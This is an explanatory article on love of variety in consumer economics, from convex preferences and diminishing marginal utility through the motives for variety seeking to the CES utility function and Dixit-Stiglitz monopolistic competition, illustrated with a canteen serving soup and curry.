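# Love of variety in economics: how a taste for variety is written down, measured and optimized

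## What a taste for variety is and where it can appear

In economics, love of variety is the gain a consumer gets from having more varieties when total spending and prices stay fixed. A variety is one distinct product or experience within a group of similar ones, such as lentil soup among lunches or one brand among breakfast cereals. Economists care about this gain because every extra product needs its own set-up. A canteen or a whole economy could save resources by making fewer things in larger batches, but somebody has to judge how much enjoyment would be lost.

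That judgement is harder than it sounds, partly because people with different tastes can create the same demand for a long menu. One diner likes two dishes on a plate. Another eats a single dish at a time but wants today's lunch to differ from yesterday's. A third always orders the same soup, and the canteen needs a long menu only because other diners have different favourites.

Consumer theory has tools for telling these diners apart. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as (1, 0) for one portion of soup and no curry. Utility is a number that is higher for bundles a person likes more. Modern theory mostly needs only the ranking of bundles, and economists call this kind of utility ordinal. In LibreTexts' *Choice with ordinal utility*, consumers need only know which combinations satisfy them equally and which satisfy them more. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that one person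 likes equally, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height.

### Two equally good lunches

Economists long thought a preference for variety was difficult to model, and several approached it indirectly, for instance by treating products as shops at different points along a street. In 1977, Dixit and Stiglitz pointed out in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* that ordinary utility theory already contained such a preference. Suppose a consumer is indifferent between a full portion of soup, (1, 0), and a full portion of curry, (0, 1). If the indifference curves bow towards the origin, as textbooks usually draw them, this consumer prefers half a portion of each, (1/2, 1/2), to a full portion of either.

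Economists describe a taste for variety using convex preferences. *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) defines preferences as convex if, whenever a person likes bundle x at least as well as bundle y, they also like any mixture tx + (1 − t)y at least as well as y, for every t between 0 and 1. Preferences are strictly convex if, for any two different bundles, the person strictly prefers every mixture with t strictly between 0 and 1 to the worse of the two. Dixit and Stiglitz's consumer has strictly convex preferences. A consumer who gains nothing by mixing can still have convex preferences, but not strictly convex ones.

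Three simple formulas, for x portions of soup and y portions of curry, show the range.

| Utility | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | strictly convex |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 1 | convex, not strictly |
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | not convex |

The figure of 1.41 means little by itself, since ordinal utility only ranks bundles. But a diner with the first formula would need two portions of soup, with no curry, to be as content as with the half-and-half plate, so for this diner the second dish is worth as much as doubling the lunch. This diner's formula belongs to the CES family, the most widely used way of writing variety into a bundle. To the second diner, soup and curry are perfect substitutes, and Dixit and Stiglitz note that diversity then has no value. The third diner would rather have a whole portion of either dish than half a portion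 of each.

The third case is a sensible preference in some circumstances. Smith and Tasnádi (2009), in *Why (and When) are Preferences Convex?*, observe that textbooks usually justify convexity with a brief appeal to introspection, and ask instead when mixing would benefit the eater. In their model, an eater needs a certain amount of a nutrient but cannot see how much of it each food contains. If the requirement is one unit, and a portion of either food may hold anything from zero to one unit, with all amounts equally likely and the two foods independent, their formula gives an eater with three portions to consume a 67% chance of getting enough from a single food and a 78% chance from an even split. With two portions, the chance is 50% either way. With one and a half portions, it is 33% from a single food and only 22% from the split, because an eater with so little food needs it to be unusually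 rich in the nutrient, and averaging two foods makes that less likely.

So the same eater, with the same need, should mix foods when food is plentiful and specialise when it is scarce. Smith and Tasnádi suggest that evolution might have shaped appetites this way, and they leave anthropologists to test the premises. The arithmetic alone shows that convexity is an assumption about circumstances as well as tastes.

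### Diminishing marginal utility

An older and more familiar explanation of why people vary what they consume is that they get tired of having more of the same. Nassau Senior gave a version of it in the 1830s in *Political Economy*, where he named "the love of variety" as one of two great sources of economic value, beside the love of distinction. He wrote that potatoes, water and salt, with a hut and a blanket, will keep a person alive, but that nobody is content with them, and a person's "first object is to vary his food". He added that two articles of one kind seldom give twice the pleasure of one. He thought the appetite for variety had limits, at least in food and drink, because he observed that most people keep to a few solid foods and even fewer drinks.

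William Stanley Jevons turned the remark about two articles into a general principle in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He imagined dividing a day's food into ten equal parts and taking them away one at a time. Losing the first part hardly matters, losing the second is noticeable, and further losses bring the person to the edge of starvation. The benefit of the last small addition, which Jevons called the final degree of utility, therefore falls as the quantity rises. Economists now call that benefit marginal utility, and its fall diminishing marginal utility. Jevons held that this was the real law underlying what he called Senior's "Law of Variety". A person switches from soup to curry because another spoonful of soup would now bring less benefit than a first spoonful of curry.

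The argument works only if the pleasure of soup does not depend on how much curry the person has eaten, and textbooks still blur this point. The caption to Macmillan's *The Changing Slope of an Indifference Curve* describes a consumer who at first gives up ten restaurant meals for one more room, then fewer and fewer for each additional room. It attributes this decline to diminishing marginal utility, though either can occur without the other.

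Beattie and LaFrance (2006), in *The Law of Demand versus Diminishing Marginal Utility*, consider the utility function x²y². If x is portions of soup and y is portions of curry, a diner with one portion of curry gets utilities of 1, 4 and 9 from one, two and three portions of soup, so each portion adds more than the one before. The indifference curves are still convex. For example, the bundles (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) both give a utility of 1, and the mixture halfway between them gives about 2.4. The diner divides the lunch budget equally between the two dishes, even though the marginal utility of each rises without limit.

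The opposite case arises when two dishes spoil each other, as with utility 10x + 10y − x² − y² − 4xy for x portions of soup and y of curry. A first portion of soup adds 9 and a second adds 7, so marginal utility diminishes, and the same is true of curry. But a first portion of curry added to one portion of soup adds only 5. Two portions of either dish give 16 and one of each gives 14, so the diner does better with a single dish even though its marginal utility diminishes.

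McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution*, a note for students, derives the condition that separates the cases. Write U_X and U_Y for the marginal utilities of the two goods, U_XX and U_YY for the rate at which each changes with its own quantity, and U_XY for the rate at which each changes with the quantity of the other good. If both marginal utilities are positive, the indifference curve is convex where

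2·U_X·U_Y·U_XY − U_Y²·U_XX − U_X²·U_YY > 0.

Diminishing marginal utility makes U_XX and U_YY negative, which increases the expression. The expression can still be negative if U_XY is negative enough, and it can stay positive when marginal utility is rising if U_XY is positive enough. If U_XY is zero, Jevons's reasoning holds.

Diminishing marginal utility also differs from convexity in a more basic way. Ordinal utility fixes only the ranking, so an economist can replace x²y² with its fourth root, √(xy), and still describe the same diner. Marginal utility rises under the first formula and falls under the second, but the indifference curves stay the same. Dittmer (2005), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility in Economics Textbooks*, therefore calls the assumption of diminishing marginal utility inconsistent with ordinal preferences. The assumption is meaningful when the numbers measure something,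 such as how much a person enjoys each successive spoonful, and anyone who works with enjoyment ratings relies on that. Convexity is the relevant property when utility represents only choices.

### Dishes that cannot share a plate

Convexity concerns mixtures, so it is of little use where people cannot make them. A diner can combine half a portion of soup with half a portion of curry, but not half a reservation at each of two restaurants. In *The Economics of Product Variety*, a survey of the field, Lancaster (1990) notes that economists devised the standard model for goods that can be divided without limit, and for choices between broad groups such as food and clothing. Some goods come only in whole units, and some are what Lancaster calls "noncombinable", meaning that a person must choose one. Strict convexity, applied literally to a group of similar brands, implies that every consumer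 would buy every brand at some set of prices. Lancaster knew of few if any real markets where individuals do that, though there are many where they buy more than one brand.

*Convex preferences*, by Richter and Rubinstein, defines convexity without using mixtures. It starts from a set of criteria by which a person ranks the options, such as how cheap a restaurant is and how near. If, on each criterion, restaurant B ranks above some restaurant that the person prefers to A, then convexity requires the person to prefer B to A. This definition works for indivisible goods such as restaurants, which nobody can average, but it loses convexity's connection with variety. It favours options with no serious weakness, and a diner could satisfy it by eating at the same decent, fairly cheap, fairly close place every night.

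Ordinary purchases reveal little about whether a person's preferences are convex. At fixed prices per portion, the diners with utilities x + y and x² + y² both spend everything on the cheaper dish, and when the prices are equal both may buy only soup. Their receipts can therefore be identical, though only the first has convex preferences. More generally, for a finite set of purchases at fixed prices, any consistent pattern of choice that fits some preference also fits a convex one, a result Quah and Tang trace to the economist Sydney Afriat in 1967. More direct choices can settle the question. A diner who turns down the half-and-half plate for a full soup, and on another occasion for a full curry, does not have convex preferences, provided the two choices reflect the same strict tastes.

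### The plate, the week and the room

So far the bundle (1/2, 1/2) has meant a single plate, but it could also be an average over days or people. Suppose ten regulars eat lunch at a canteen for ten days, and the canteen sells them fifty portions of soup and fifty of curry. Every regular may have eaten half a portion of each dish every day, or alternated between soup one day and curry the next. Or five of them may have eaten only soup and the other five only curry. The average lunch is half soup and half curry in all three cases, although in the last two no one ate that lunch.

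Dixit and Stiglitz acknowledged part of this ambiguity. Their utility function can describe a representative consumer, an imaginary buyer whose choices reproduce the demand of a whole population. They noted that diversity might then mean either that each consumer diversifies or that different consumers use different varieties. Lancaster opens his survey with the same distinction. The distinction matters in practice. If the canteen drops curry, the diners who mix their plates all lose a little, while in the divided canteen five people lose their favourite lunch and the other five are unaffected. A planner who gives everyone half-and-half plates would please the first group and annoy everyone in the second.

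A bundle has no order in time, so five soups and five curries make the same bundle whether the diner alternates them or eats all the soups first. In 1854, well before Jevons, the Prussian civil servant Hermann Heinrich Gossen gave a reason why the order might matter. Tubaro (2014) explains in *A Tale of Two Destinies* that Gossen first stated his principle of diminishing enjoyment in terms of time: the pleasure of an activity declines as it continues, until the person has had enough. He then derived the version about quantities from this one.

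From this he concluded that a person with limited time should stop each pleasure when all of them have fallen to the same intensity. If the pleasure of eating soup begins at 10 and that of eating curry at 8, and each falls by one unit a minute, a diner with ten minutes should spend six on the soup and four on the curry, leaving both at 4. The diner varies the meal within a single sitting only because each dish gives less pleasure the longer it is eaten.

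Gossen's other postulate was that a repeated pleasure starts lower than it did before and reaches satiety sooner, and that both effects are stronger when the gap is shorter. A diner who has soup on Monday will therefore enjoy it less on Tuesday than if they wait until Friday. This gives them a reason to alternate soup with curry, but the reason depends on timing, which a count of each dish leaves out. Later models of satiation include this effect. Gossen suggested that there must be a best frequency for repeating each pleasure, but did not prove it. When the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen tried to work out this frequency more than a century later, he found no general solution.

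Hardly anyone read Gossen at the time. According to HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, he withdrew the unsold copies of his book shortly before his death in 1858, and it became better known only after Robert Adamson, a Manchester philosopher, found a copy in the British Museum in 1878 and told Jevons. By then Jevons had published a theory built on quantities. Economists kept Gossen's falling curve and his rule for dividing a budget, but made much less use of his observations on repetition.

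Anyone who wants to write down an objective that values variety has to decide whether to look for variety within one person's consumption at a given time, over time, or across people. They also have to choose which formula should reward it there and what evidence would show that the people concerned want it.

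## Deciding what the variety is wanted for

A diner who has soup on Monday and curry on Tuesday could have any of several reasons. Soup may be less enjoyable two days in a row, or the diner may want something new after a dull week. The diner may have bought both dishes on Sunday without knowing which would appeal later, or may be trying the curry to find out whether it is good. Or the diner may want to seem adventurous to colleagues. The lunches are the same in each case, but the diner's next choice will depend on the reason.

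The main distinction is between intrinsic variety, which a person wants for itself, and instrumental variety, which a person wants for something else it brings. Researchers disagree about how to classify some reasons for wanting variety.

### Sorting the motives

McAlister and Pessemier (1982), in *Variety seeking behavior*, divided varied behaviour into direct and derived. Direct varied behaviour is switching for the sake of change, whichever brands are involved. Derived varied behaviour has some other cause. *El Comportamiento variado del consumidor* (Berné Manero and Martínez Caraballo, 2008), a review in Spanish, gives the examples of a product with several uses, a shop that has run out of the usual brand, and a promotion on another brand.

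Kahn (1995), in *Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services*, grouped the reasons for seeking variety under three motives: satiation or stimulation, the external situation (such as a price cut), and uncertainty about future preferences. Neither scheme exactly matches the division between intrinsic and instrumental reasons. McAlister and Pessemier, for instance, counted the need for a distinct identity among the direct motives, although a diner who orders unusual dishes to stand out wants more than a change of dish.

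Relief from satiation is the hardest motive to classify. A diner who is tired of soup wants curry because curry is now more enjoyable, and would stay with soup if every bowl were as good as the first. Variety is then a means to enjoyment, but enjoyment is much of the reason for choosing one lunch over another, not an outside goal like health or reputation. McAlister and Pessemier class satiation as a direct motive, as do van Trijp (1995), in *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, and most marketing researchers since.

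In an objective, the name given to an effect matters less than where it enters the formula. If the formula already scores a second bowl of soup lower because the diner has just had one, alternation follows without a separate reward for variety. Adding that reward would count the same benefit twice.

### Taking the benefit away

If people want variety because of something it brings, they should stop varying their choices once they can get that thing another way or no longer need it. Each motive can be tested by checking whether they do.

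| What variety might bring | How to remove the need for it |
|---|---|
| Relief from satiation | Leave long gaps between servings |
| Stimulation | Provide stimulation from another source |
| A hedge against uncertain tastes | Let people choose when they are about to eat |
| Information | Let people learn about every option first |
| A good impression | Let people choose and eat in private |

If variety disappears when a motive for it is removed, that motive explained it. If some variety remains, there must be another motive, but not necessarily an intrinsic taste for variety. Nobody can remove every possible benefit of variety at once, so the evidence for an intrinsic taste is always the variety that remains once the known benefits are removed.

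A cheaper method is to ask people why they switch brands. Van Trijp used a large consumer panel that recorded brand choices and reasons for switching. Switching for its own sake was more common among products that people buy for pleasure and products they do not think about much. Asking separates a change of mood from a response to a discount, which purchase records alone often cannot do, but it relies on people knowing their own reasons.

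### Trying things to find out

Information is the easiest benefit to remove, because people acquire it as they choose. In 1964 W. T. Tucker, a professor at the University of Texas, gave 42 women twelve successive choices among four brands of bread that were identical except for the letters L, M, P and H. According to the newsletter Repeat, 29 of the women tried all four brands in their first four choices. Most of the women were evidently exploring, since only about four would have done this if everyone had chosen at random.

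What happened next is less clear. Puig (2022), in *Taste for Variety*, says that people in Tucker's experiment, and in a similar one by McConnell in 1968, first explored the unfamiliar products and then alternated among the ones they preferred. If so, they still wanted variety after they no longer needed information. The published figures fit the exploration better than the alternation. Half of Tucker's women went on to choose one brand three times in a row, which was Tucker's definition of loyalty. This is weak evidence of loyalty, since a person choosing at random has about a 42% chance of doing the same in twelve attempts, but it hardly shows a general move towards alternation.

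McConnell's figures are stronger evidence that people settle on a favourite. Hilgenkamp and Shanteau (2010), in *Functional Measurement Analysis of Brand Equity*, report that McConnell offered people three beers at different prices, and 47% chose one brand in at least three-quarters of the trials. When McConnell later offered them money to choose the beer they had picked least, people tended to switch and then go back to their favourite. So nearly half of these drinkers mostly stopped varying their choice once they knew what they liked. The others kept mixing, though some may just have needed longer to decide.

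### Keeping options open

A person can also value a long menu while intending to eat only one thing from it. Suppose a diner does not know which dish will appeal tomorrow. Write s for a possible state of the diner's tastes, p(s) for its probability, and u(x, s) for the utility of dish x in that state. If the diner will know their tastes by the time they choose, a menu M is worth

V(M) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s),

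where the maximum is over the dishes x on the menu and the sum is over the states s.

Suppose a diner has a 60% chance of wanting soup and a 40% chance of wanting curry, and gets a utility of 10 from the dish they want and 4 from the other. A menu with only soup is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. A menu with both is worth 10. The curry therefore adds 2.4, although the diner will probably not order it. If the diner were certain to want soup, the curry would add nothing.

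Economists call this a preference for flexibility. David Kreps showed in 1979 that the formula also describes people who don't consciously weigh up their future moods. People behave as if they were maximising an expression of this kind whenever they meet three conditions: they rank menus consistently, they never mind having extra options, and if adding some dishes to a menu brings them no benefit, adding those dishes to a longer version of that menu brings none either.

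Flexibility can also produce variety in what people buy. Suppose the same diner must buy two days' lunches on Sunday, and that their tastes on the two days are independent. Two soups have an expected utility of 15.2 and two curries 12.8. One of each gives 16.88, because the diner can eat whichever appeals on the first day and has a 48% chance of wanting the other on the second. The diner should therefore buy one of each, even though they would choose the same dish twice 52% of the time if they bought lunch each day.

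This matches a well-known 1990 finding by Itamar Simonson. In one experiment, as Daniel Read recounts, people chose three snacks to eat on three specific days. Those who chose all three in advance picked a more varied set than those who chose each snack on the day. People who can wait to choose don't need to hedge, so they choose less variety. But hedging may not fully explain this. *Is variety the spice of life?* describes a shopper who likes strawberry yogurt best, buys some vanilla for the week as well, and ends up with too much vanilla. The shopper may have expected to tire of strawberry sooner than they did. Researchers have tested this possibility by comparing what people choose with what they enjoy.

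### Impressing other people

Wanting to impress others can lead people towards variety or away from it. *Variety-Seeking Behavior in Consumption* (Zhang, 2022), a review of 61 articles, describes research by Sela and colleagues on people who want to look knowledgeable. Novices choose more variety because they think expertise means knowing a category's whole range, while experts choose less because they think it means being able to pick out the good options. A canteen that added dishes to please status-conscious diners would therefore help novices but not experts.

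Zhang also cites a finding by Goukens and colleagues that people focused on their own private thoughts and feelings are less inclined to choose a varied set. This may be because people choose some variety to impress others, although attending to one's own tastes might also make a favourite easier to identify.

### The case for stimulation

The best-developed argument that people want variety for its own sake comes from psychology. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity, argued around 1960 that people and other animals seek a moderate level of stimulation and explore when they have too little. The economist Tibor Scitovsky brought this idea into economics in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). He thought economists had concentrated on comfort, which comes from satisfying needs, and neglected the pleasure of novelty, without which a comfortable person can still be bored.

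Van Trijp's version compares the stimulation a person is getting with the level that is best for them. When the person is bored with a product, or satiated with one of its attributes, such as flavour, stimulation is too low and switching raises it. Van Trijp treats curiosity as a third process, in which an untried product creates slightly too much stimulation until the person tries it. In all three cases, switching is pleasant in itself.

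A simple formula captures the main idea. Let a be the stimulation a diner gets from the rest of the day, v the stimulation from varying lunch, and a* the best total. Utility from stimulation could then be

−(a + v − a*)².

If a* is 10 and a quiet day provides 6, the diner does best with 4 units from lunch. On a busy day that provides 9, one unit is enough, and on a day that provides 10 or more, the diner is better off with the usual soup. The value of variety at lunch therefore depends on what else happens that day.

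Satya Menon and Barbara Kahn tested this prediction in 1995 by providing stimulation from another source. Mukherjee (2017), in *While habits try to stick to you, your brain wants to try*, describes one of the experiments. People chose a brand of chips and a drink on each of four days. Everyone had the same four brands of chips to choose from, but the drinks differed:

- One group chose among the same four colas every day.
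- Another group had the colas on two days and lemon-lime drinks on the other two.
- The last group alternated between colas and fruit juices, which people saw as a bigger change.

The group with only colas switched chips most, the group with lemon-lime drinks switched less, and the group with juices switched least. Boredom with one brand of chips cannot easily explain this, because the chips were the same for everyone. People who got variety from the drinks seem to have needed less of it from the chips. The effect weakened when Menon and Kahn also put people in a good mood.

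Lack of stimulation seems to work in the opposite direction. Zhang describes a study in which Huang and colleagues looked at purchases by about 60,000 American households around the change to daylight saving time, when people lose sleep. Households bought more varied products when they were short of sleep, and the researchers concluded that sleepy people use variety to stay awake.

The stimulation account is easy to fit to results after the fact because nobody observes the best level of stimulation directly. Zhang reports that mild good moods increased variety seeking in one set of experiments, while very good moods reduced it in another. The researchers who found the reduction suggested that switching between candy bars was too tame for people in such a state. One could also argue that those people were already stimulated enough. Both explanations use the same theory but make opposite assumptions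 about whether the person needs more stimulation.

There is also good evidence that satiation matters separately. Inman (2001), in work that Zhang summarises, followed almost 2,000 consumers' purchases of tortilla chips and cake mixes for three years and found that people switched flavours more than brands. If they had wanted only the stimulation of choosing something different, a new brand might have done as well, whereas someone tired of a taste needs a new flavour.

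### Monkeys who gave up their favourite food

Animals are useful here because they are unlikely to choose variety in order to look sophisticated. In *How to spend a token?*, Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2010) studied eight captive capuchins, which are omnivores like humans. The monkeys had learned to exchange tokens for food. One kind of token bought a piece of the monkey's favourite food. The other let the monkey choose one piece from a tray holding that favourite and nine foods it liked less.

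In the first condition, the nine foods were moderately attractive. In earlier tests, a monkey needed between two and three pieces of one of them to give up one piece of the favourite. In the second condition, the foods were less attractive, and a monkey needed between three and four pieces. Each monkey chose between tokens 400 times per condition. On average, they chose the variety token 74% of the time in the first condition and 65% in the second. One monkey was too unwell to take part in the second condition.

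That alone might mean that monkeys like having a choice, but a monkey that only liked choosing could take the variety token and then pick its favourite. In the first condition, all eight monkeys picked the less-liked foods significantly more often. Half the monkeys were also given a choice among ten identical pieces of the favourite in exchange for the other token, and this did not make that token more popular. The results were weaker in the second condition, where only three of the seven monkeys clearly preferred the less-liked foods after choosing the variety token. Three were indifferent, and one usually took its favourite.

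The researchers then looked for signs of satiation, and found that a monkey's choices of a particular food fell significantly during only about 17% of sessions. Addessi and colleagues concluded that a need for stimulation was the most important immediate cause. This may be too confident, because a monkey that rotates its foods from the beginning might never eat enough of one to show a decline, even if it is rotating them to avoid satiation. The monkeys also showed signs of tiring of their favourites over the weeks. In the first condition, four monkeys took the less-liked foods more and more often, and by the end only three of the eight still ranked their original favourite first.

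Nutrition is a less likely explanation, but the experiment does not rule it out. The monkeys had a full meal every afternoon, and the test foods in the first condition supplied only about 4% as much energy as their normal diet. But those foods supplied 14% as much fat, and the favourite and less-liked foods contained different proportions of nutrients. The experiment does show that some animals will repeatedly give up a food they prefer in exchange for variety, even when they have no need to impress others or hedge against an uncertain future.

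### Could variety always be instrumental?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see the appetite for variety as a means of staying alive. Addessi and colleagues suggest three ways in which varied eating helps an omnivore survive: it avoids dependence on a food that might run out, supplies nutrients that no single food contains, and limits the dose of any one toxin. Menon and Kahn's experiment also seems to support the sceptic. If variety in drinks can replace variety in chips, people wanted stimulation, and varied chips were only one way to get it.

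The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two because it explains why an animal has an appetite but not what the animal wants. Sweet things taste good because sugar was useful to our ancestors, but people with plenty of calories still want dessert. Similarly, a well-fed monkey may still want variety when it has no nutritional use for it.

The argument from stimulation is harder to answer because it depends on what counts as "something else". If stimulation is a separate good that music, conversation or a walk could supply equally well, variety at lunch is instrumental. If being stimulated is simply what enjoying variety feels like, the taste is intrinsic, but it is a taste for variety in life as a whole, not in chips. Menon and Kahn's results are consistent with either view, and both views imply that someone who values chips and drinks separately, with a bonus for variety in each,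 will overstate the bonuses' combined value.

### Putting the cause into the formula

Past choices may not show why a person wants variety, even when a formula fits those choices well. In Puig's model, a person's enjoyment of a product falls each time they consume it and recovers while they consume something else. Puig presents this as satiation, but notes that a need for stimulation is entirely consistent with the same model and would change only how its parameters are interpreted.

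The interpretation matters when circumstances change. Suppose a canteen fits such a model to a year of lunches, and the model predicts very well how diners alternate between soup and curry. Then the office moves from a quiet industrial estate to the middle of a lively city. The model will still work if the diners alternated because they got tired of each dish, since they will carry on doing so. But if they alternated because their days were dull, many will now settle for their favourite, and the canteen will keep cooking a second dish to provide variety they no longer want.

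A formula for instrumental variety should include whatever makes the variety useful. For satiation, that is what the person has eaten and when. For stimulation, it is the person's other sources of stimulation, and for hedging, it is the probabilities of different tastes. If the diner is exploring, the value of trying a dish should fall as they learn about it. With a constant bonus for variety, the formula would keep recommending a curry they already know they dislike.

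## Writing variety into one bundle: the CES function

Economists often write down a taste for variety without specifying what causes it. Their usual formula is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, which needs only the quantities in a bundle. For n varieties in quantities x₁ to xₙ, utility is

U = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1.

The inner power creates the taste for variety. With ρ below 1, half a portion counts for more than half as much as a whole one, so two half-portions of different dishes give a higher total than a full portion of either. The outer power puts utility into convenient units without changing the ranking of bundles, so a diner who eats four portions of soup and nothing else has a utility of 4. With ρ = 1/2, the formula is the square of the earlier √x + √y, and the half-and-half plate has a utility of 2.

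The elasticity of substitution, σ, comes from the same number:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

It describes how the diner responds to prices. A diner who has divided the budget as well as possible gets the same marginal utility from the last penny spent on each dish. In the CES function, the marginal utility of a dish is proportional to x^(ρ−1), so two dishes at prices p₁ and p₂ must satisfy (x₁/x₂)^(ρ−1) = p₁/p₂. Rearranging gives

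x₁/x₂ = (p₂/p₁)^σ.

If soup and curry start at the same price and soup then becomes 10% cheaper, the diner buys 23% more soup than curry when σ is 2, and 69% more when σ is 5. The elasticity is called constant because these percentages do not depend on how much the diner eats or how many other dishes there are.

### What a longer menu is worth

Suppose a diner has a budget E and can choose among n varieties, each at price p. The diner does best by spending the same amount on each, because all varieties enter the formula in the same way and the preferences are strictly convex. The value of the menu then follows in four steps.

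1. Each variety gets E/n of the budget, which buys a quantity E/(np).
2. The sum inside the bracket has n equal terms, so it comes to n · (E/(np))^ρ, or n^(1−ρ) · (E/p)^ρ.
3. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives n^((1−ρ)/ρ) · E/p.
4. Since 1 − ρ = 1/σ and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, the exponent (1 − ρ)/ρ equals 1/(σ − 1).

The result is

U = n^(1/(σ−1)) · E/p.

E/p is the number of portions the budget buys, which doesn't depend on how many varieties are on the menu. The other factor, n^(1/(σ−1)), represents the love of variety. Doubling n multiplies utility by 2^(1/(σ−1)), so the proportional gain depends only on σ.

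| σ | ρ | Exponent on n | Effect on utility of doubling n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | four times as high |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | twice as high |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 | up 19% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | up 8% |

Utility in this formula rises in proportion to the budget, so a percentage gain in utility from variety is equivalent to the same percentage increase in the budget. At σ = 5, doubling the number of dishes would make a diner as happy as having 19% more to spend.

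*Love-for-Variety* (Matsuyama and Ushchev, 2023) measures love of variety as the percentage gain in utility from having 1% more varieties. For the CES function, this is 1/(σ − 1) however many varieties there already are, so going from two dishes to four raises utility by the same percentage as going from 200 to 400. Each additional dish still adds a smaller percentage than the one before. At σ = 5, the second dish adds 19%, the eleventh adds 2.4% and the hundred-and-first adds 0.25%.

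With a lower σ, the results become harder to believe. At σ = 2, utility is proportional to n, so the hundredth dish adds as much utility as the second. At σ = 1.5, utility is proportional to n². For a diner who can afford one portion in total, the second dish adds 3 portions' worth of utility and the tenth adds 19. Few people value each new dish more than the last, so an estimate of σ below 2 should make an economist suspicious of the formula or the data.

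### Interchangeable and essential varieties

As ρ approaches 1, σ grows without limit and the exponent on n approaches zero. At ρ = 1 the varieties are perfect substitutes, as in the earlier formula x + y.

At the other end of the range, every variety becomes essential. The outer power 1/ρ has no meaning at ρ = 0, but as ρ gets close to zero the ranking of bundles approaches the ranking given by the product x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ. One missing dish makes the whole product zero. Negative values of ρ have the same effect. With ρ = −1 and two dishes,

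U = 1/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂).

Four portions of each dish give a utility of 2. As the amount of curry approaches zero, 1/x₂ grows without limit and utility falls towards zero, no matter how much soup there is. Alfaro (2023) notes in *Review of the CES Demand* that as σ approaches zero, the goods become perfect complements, like left and right shoes.

Dixit and Stiglitz required ρ to be positive because they wanted to study which products an economy should do without, a question that makes no sense if people need all of them. In *On the Dixit-Stiglitz Model of Monopolistic Competition*, d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (1996) point out that when σ is 1 or less, firms cannot be free to decide whether to enter the market, because utility is zero unless every product is made.

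When ρ is negative, the formula for the value of a longer menu also reverses, so that adding goods lowers utility. At ρ = −1 the exponent on n is −2, so doubling n cuts utility to a quarter. This is reasonable if n counts the ingredients a recipe requires, since a given budget buys less of each ingredient when more are required. It is the wrong formula for a menu, because people can ignore whatever they don't want.

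### How many dishes to cook

So far a longer menu has cost nothing. Suppose instead that each variety takes a units of resources to set up, plus one unit for every portion, and that the canteen has R units in total. If it makes x portions of each of n varieties, then n(a + x) = R. The number of portions is R − an, and utility is

U = n^(1/(σ−1)) · (R − an).

Adding varieties raises the first factor and lowers the second. A 1% increase in n raises the first by about 1/(σ − 1) per cent and lowers the second by about an/(R − an) per cent. The best menu is the one at which these are equal, which gives

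n = R/(aσ) and x = a(σ − 1).

With R = 100 and a = 1, the canteen should make 20 varieties of 4 portions each if σ is 5, and 50 varieties of 1 portion each if σ is 2. The table compares these with some other menus.

| Varieties | Portions of each | Total portions | Utility at σ = 5 | Utility at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 160 | 900 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | **169** | 1,600 |
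| 50 | 1 | 50 | 133 | **2,500** |
| 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 60 | 1,600 |

The two utility columns describe different diners, so utilities can be compared only within a column. At σ = 5, a canteen that makes 10 varieties instead of 20 loses only 5% of utility. Getting σ badly wrong reduces utility more. If the canteen assumes σ is 2 when it is really 5, it makes 50 varieties and loses 21%. If it assumes σ is 5 when it is really 2, it makes 20 varieties and loses 36%.

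The best menu always uses a share 1/σ of the resources for set-ups, which is a fifth at σ = 5 and half at σ = 2. The size of each batch does not depend on R, so a canteen with twice the resources should offer twice as many dishes and make the same amount of each. The corresponding result for firms is that they are the same size in a small market as in a large one. Thisse and Ushchev (2016), in *Monopolistic competition without apology*, regard this as one of the model's major weaknesses.

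The best number of varieties grows without limit as the set-up cost falls towards zero. At σ = 5, the best menu has 200 varieties of 0.4 portions each when the set-up cost is 0.1, and 2,000 varieties of 0.04 portions each when it is 0.01. The canteen makes 80 portions in total in both cases, but utility rises by 78% each time the set-up cost falls by a factor of ten. If the set-up cost is zero, there is no best number, because adding another variety always raises utility.

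Lancaster agrees that low set-up costs favour variety. He writes that with no economies of scale, it would be best to make products to each person's specification. If everyone has a favourite, that means at most one product per person, whereas under the CES function a single diner would want infinitely many.

### Does a market offer too many products?

The canteen's manager can choose n, but in a market the number of products depends on how many firms expect to make a profit. In 1933 the American economist Edward Chamberlin described a kind of market he called monopolistic competition. Each firm sells a slightly different product, so it can charge more than its marginal cost without losing all its customers. But new firms keep entering until profits disappear.

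Until the 1970s, Lancaster says, almost all economists thought such markets produced too much variety. Chamberlin's firms could have lowered their average costs by producing more, so it seemed that fewer firms with longer production runs could supply the same amount more cheaply. Economists called this excess capacity. Thisse and Ushchev write that during the Great Depression it looked like evidence that competition wasted resources.

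The canteen example shows the flaw in the argument. With 20 varieties, each portion takes 1.25 units of resources, including set-up. With a single variety, it would take about 1.01. By the old standard, the canteen should therefore make one dish, but at σ = 5 that would reduce utility from 169 to 99. Stiglitz writes in *Monopolistic competition, the Dixit–Stiglitz model, and economic analysis* (2017) that the old analysis ignored the reason firms could charge more than marginal cost, which was that people valued having different products.

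A market can reach the best menu by itself. Suppose a separate firm makes each dish, and diners spend all 100 units of their income on lunch. A firm whose customers have an elasticity of σ makes the most profit by charging σ/(σ − 1) times its marginal cost. At σ = 5 the price is 1.25, so the firm earns 0.25 on each portion and must sell four to cover its set-up cost of 1. Diners buy 80 portions at that price, enough for 20 firms, which gives the same menu the canteen manager would have chosen.

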